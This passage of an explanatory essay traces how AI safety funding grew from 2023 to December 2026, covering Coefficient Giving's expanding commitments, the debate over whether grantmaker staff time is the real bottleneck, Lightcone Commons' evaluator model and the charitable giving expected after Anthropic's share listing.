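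The critic then asked him to name one kind of research that public funding would have prevented. Wentworth said this was the wrong question and told a story about a farmer who ties a ribbon round a tree to mark where a leprechaun's gold is buried. When the farmer returns with a shovel, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Wentworth's point was that good research might still happen, but newcomers and funders would not be able to find it among the bad.

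The critic wanted more evidence than a story and proposed a simpler model, in which more money and more secure jobs lead more people to work on the problem. France has unusually many permanent, publicly funded research posts for its population. French mathematicians had won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, compared with 15 for the United States, which has about five times as many people. The critic added that Wentworth's own research was closer to pure mathematics than to cancer research.

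Another commenter objected that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas the mathematics in an alignment paper can be correct and have nothing to do with real AI systems. The commenter asked why private funders would choose any better if nobody could tell good alignment research from bad. No one answered this directly. Wentworth came closest when he said that private funders had understood the problem early. That would be less true of the new donors he expected now that alignment had become mainstream.

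## How the limit moved between 2024 and December 2026

Open Philanthropy's AI safety budget grew despite its shortage of grantmakers in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. That is more than ten times the 2022 tally of just over $70 million by a commenter on Wentworth's post, though the totals may not cover exactly the same kinds of grant.

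### A larger budget in 2024 and 2025

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra avoided open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications. Two years later Open Philanthropy issued one, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million for technical work over five months, with more available if enough proposals were good. A funder short of money would not usually make that offer. The limit on this call was the quality of the proposals and the time staff had to read them.

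Some groups lost funding while total spending rose to a record. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna finance Open Philanthropy, stopped funding several areas, including research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Groups in those areas could lose their main funder as a result.

### What funders gave and planned in 2026

Several other funders were growing too, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on where to give; Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems; and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

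| Funder | Earlier giving | 2026 figure | What the 2026 figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025 | Over $1 billion | Commitments expected by the end of the year |
| Longview | Over $60 million in 2025 | About $177 million by June | Donors' money it had directed to AI risk |
| Macroscopic | Less than a third of its 2026 figure | Up to $100 million | Planned |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30–40 million a year | $20–40 million | Planned |
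| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million for community nonprofits in 2025 | $1 billion for all causes | Planned; it had announced about $130 million by the middle of the year |

Adding up the column would give too high a total, because funders sometimes pay into each other's programmes and much of the OpenAI Foundation's money is unrelated to safety. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism.

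Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, but grantees will spend some of the money committed in 2026 over several years. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. These three grants total nearly $300 million.

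Coefficient Giving hurried mainly because its leaders had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and because they expected a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the leaders wanted to build up the field before the new donors' money arrived.

Governments had also begun to fund alignment research, a step Wentworth had opposed in 2023. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first grants from the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute with outside partners. The fund is a tiny fraction of the $100 billion a year that Wentworth and his critic had argued about.

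The Long-Term Future Fund did not share in the growth. It had usually given about $6 million a year, and its part-time staff added up to roughly one full-time worker. By mid-2026 it had published no grants made after early 2024. In April 2026 it said that it was in a transitional period and looking for new leaders, and that applicants could expect delays. Its managers had worried about finding a new chair in 2023, so the fund, which was central to Wentworth's account, now seemed to be short of people at least as much as money.

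### The case that grantmakers are the bottleneck

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that the field had too few grantmakers. He expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year. Dozens of other philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and most of them depended on the same few advisers to find and check projects.

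He estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, that money would usually stay in an account for another year. It often hired fewer people than planned because, when a strong candidate declined, there was nobody else it wanted to hire.

The $30 million figure is plausible as an average. Coefficient Giving had roughly 30 people working on AI safety grants in mid-2026, and $1 billion divided among them is about $33 million each. The average is a weaker guide to what one more person would add, because some of the grants a new hire handled would have gone ahead anyway, perhaps a few months later, and the best opportunities probably already had someone's attention. Muehlhauser was also advertising jobs, which gave him a reason to stress how much they mattered.

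His account of where the time goes is more informative. Coefficient Giving makes three kinds of AI grant:

- It funds proposals that people send in, often after reshaping them.
- It renews grants to existing groups and pushes the best ones to expand.
- It decides what organisation is missing, finds someone to found it and helps that person get started.

Creating new organisations takes by far the most staff time per dollar. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes the work of persuading a suitable founder to take the money and adapting the project to that person's strengths. Muehlhauser's team wanted to do more of this because it had received no good applications for many of the gaps it saw, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies. It closed an open call for proposals to free up the time. Some applicants therefore lost a way to apply, even though the funder had more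 money than its staff could give away.

In September Coefficient Giving opened a different call, *Project Tailwind*, inviting people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. It warned that it would not answer every submission, that software would filter out any that were off topic or seemed to be AI-generated, and that it might close the call if too many arrived.

### Objections to the staffing argument

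One commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, could not reconcile the argument with their view that five well-known groups could each use another $10 million: Palisade and METR, which study dangerous AI behaviour and capabilities; Apollo Research; the training programme MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. SFF's part-time evaluators direct millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of work. The commenter argued that if these quick judgements are good enough, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if they aren't, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

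Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser did not discuss them individually, but he gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving rates highly can still be short of money, not all of which indicate a lack of staff.

| Muehlhauser's reason | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| The group wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and other money is harder to find. | Money from other donors |
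| The group could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar. | Money, since a lower bar would cost more |
| The group has become able to use more money since its last grant, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months. | Evaluation capacity |
| The group is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion. | Evaluation capacity |

He added that outsiders may not have heard about a large grant that Coefficient Giving has just approved. He suspected that evaluators with more time and background knowledge would have decided some of SFF's grants differently. He said that SFF mostly responds to applications, while most of the new staff time on his own team would go into strategy and founding organisations.

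This answers only part of the objection. Part-time evaluators may be poor at designing an organisation from scratch, but that does not explain why they could not help with the queue of renewals. One reader suggested a simpler remedy, in which Coefficient Giving would tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each group, so that SFF could concentrate on good groups that were just waiting their turn.

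A different commenter compared the number of grantmakers with the size of the field. Extrapolating from earlier estimates, the commenter arrived at about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and perhaps 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten people, that is about three organisations per grantmaker, and many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants. The commenter thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than that.

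A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out people who would join the field if funded. Grantmakers also do much more than accept or reject proposals. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, lists advising grantees on strategy, writing memos, training colleagues and introducing possible collaborators. The first commenter found the reply unconvincing, because almost anyone could in principle join the field, and at some ratio it must be better for grantmakers to do the research themselves.

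Neither side had a figure for how much good an extra hour of a grantmaker's time does, which would have settled the question. The ratio shows that existing grantees should not take up all of a grantmaker's time, but not whether the advice and the search for founders are worth the remaining hours.

Someone else asked why Coefficient Giving did not investigate grants less thoroughly. Its grantmakers spend much of their time forming their own detailed view of each project, and a rougher check would let the same staff make more grants. By September Coefficient Giving had moved partly in this direction, and a typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after his first conversation with staff, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got approval for $10 million towards an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

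Even so, staff time remained "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact" at Coefficient Giving. Faster checks had let each person move more money, but the plans had grown accordingly. Coefficient Giving also expected to keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones, so its funding bar still kept some applicants out.

A shortage of experienced people also limited hiring. Hazell had once written that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six years of experience. This prompted the complaint that public appeals attracted thousands of people who had no chance of being hired. Muehlhauser disagreed with Hazell, because his team had hired several people straight from university who were soon directing large sums in grants. But each new junior grantmaker needs an experienced manager, and there are few of those. Hazell later agreed that experienced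 people were the scarcer group.

### Who still lacked money

An angry commenter under the same post said that training programmes kept telling rejected applicants that, with enough funding, they would have accepted everyone eligible. This account is second-hand, and programmes may blame their budgets to soften a rejection. But it fits Muehlhauser's four reasons, under which a programme could be turning people away for lack of money while its largest funder has unspent money.

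Individuals and new projects had fewer places to apply while the LTFF was in transition. Manifund, a platform where selected people called regrantors can make small grants quickly, gave about $3 million in the first half of 2026. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, began making fast grants that year and planned to expand them from about $400,000 to about $4 million. Together the two programmes roughly replaced the LTFF's old spending, but they were very small for a field in which one organisation could receive $160 million.

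A small grant can matter a great deal to a new organisation. In August 2023, a month after Wentworth's post, four people used Manifund to give $143,000 to Timaeus, an alignment research group that had no other money yet. Timaeus later merged with Resolution. *Regranting in 2026* treats the grant as an investment in a start-up and calculates that it would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting altogether. The calculation measures success by the size of a later grant, so it shows that Timaeus impressed Coefficient Giving but not how much its research achieved. Timaeus is also a single example, chosen after it had succeeded. Still, the 2023 shortage affected this kind of applicant, and some of the groups that closed or never started might have grown in the same way.

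Political advocacy groups had a different difficulty. One critic counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the field's grantmaking teams, and argued that such teams see the merits of research proposals more easily and often know the researchers personally. Written scoring rules might correct for this, but the critic found that major AI safety funders did not use them. If the critic is right, hiring more grantmakers from the same background would do little for advocacy groups.

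Before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, and that public argument was a small part of the work. A funder that believes this will turn down some public campaigns even when it has the money and staff to support them. But Coefficient Giving later hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

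### Lightcone Commons

The people who ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023 launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 as another way around the shortage of evaluators. It pays part-time evaluators to recommend grants, and any number of donors can use their advice. Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, set a minimum of $100,000 a year for donors and described plans for about $20 million of grants in the first round, with another round every three months. Applications closed on 23 August, and the organisers have since decided which grants to make.

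Evaluators receive 2% of the money donors assign to them, so a $20 million round would pay them a total of $400,000. Lightcone takes another 3%. Evaluators can recommend groups that never applied, and donors see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money.

When two donors want to fund the same project, they share its cost in proportion to what each is giving in the round. If one is giving $3 million and the other $1 million, the first pays $75,000 towards a $100,000 project and the second pays $25,000. This gives donors less reason to wait for others to pay first.

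The first round's planned size was four times Lightspeed's original budget and about twice what Lightspeed recommended. By the low end of Habryka's estimate, it would have covered the good proposals Lightspeed received. It might not have been enough for the good proposals of 2026, because the field, its ambitions, salaries and computing budgets had all grown.

Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, expected a lot of new money from people selling shares in AI companies. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he predicted that by default they would give it away badly, because good projects are hard to find and applicants have an incentive to oversell themselves.

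### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) put the initial public offering at $81.3 billion, at $83 a share, the most any company had raised in one. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the sale had closed and that the banks had exercised their option to buy extra shares.

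The listing matters to AI safety because many of the company's founders and staff intend to give money away and can sell shares now or will be able to soon. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Anthropic also planned to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund.

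Little of this had reached any charity by December. Many employees could not sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Canelakes (2026) noted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their promise. Much of the money may also go to charities working on global health, poverty and animal welfare, which hope for it too.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected about $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed. Less than 3% of either sum would match everything Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Without many more evaluators, most of the money for AI safety would join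 the queue that Muehlhauser described.

The value of the founders' pledge changes with Anthropic's share price. The pledge was worth about $150 billion when the shares opened at $111.50, but the shares soon fell back to about $100 that day, which reduced it to about $135 billion. The $15 billion difference is about 15 times Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety commitments for the year.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Austin Chen (2026) asked whether AI companies could crash as FTX had, and considered an 80% fall in the value or revenue of the leading companies within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. A fall of that size from the initial price would cut the founders' pledge to about $22 billion. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also had much of their wealth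 in AI, in which case SFF, Coefficient Giving and the new donors would all have less to give at the same time.

Another person Chen consulted wondered whether this would matter, because money for AI safety might be worth much less if AI had stalled. That depends on why the shares fell. If AI stopped improving, the work would become less urgent. But a company can lose most of its value to a competitor while the technology keeps advancing, and Chen raised the possibility that the government might shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival. The risks would then remain, but the donors would have less to give. Groups that had hired staff because they expected donations would suffer most, as some of the Future Fund's grantees did in 2022.
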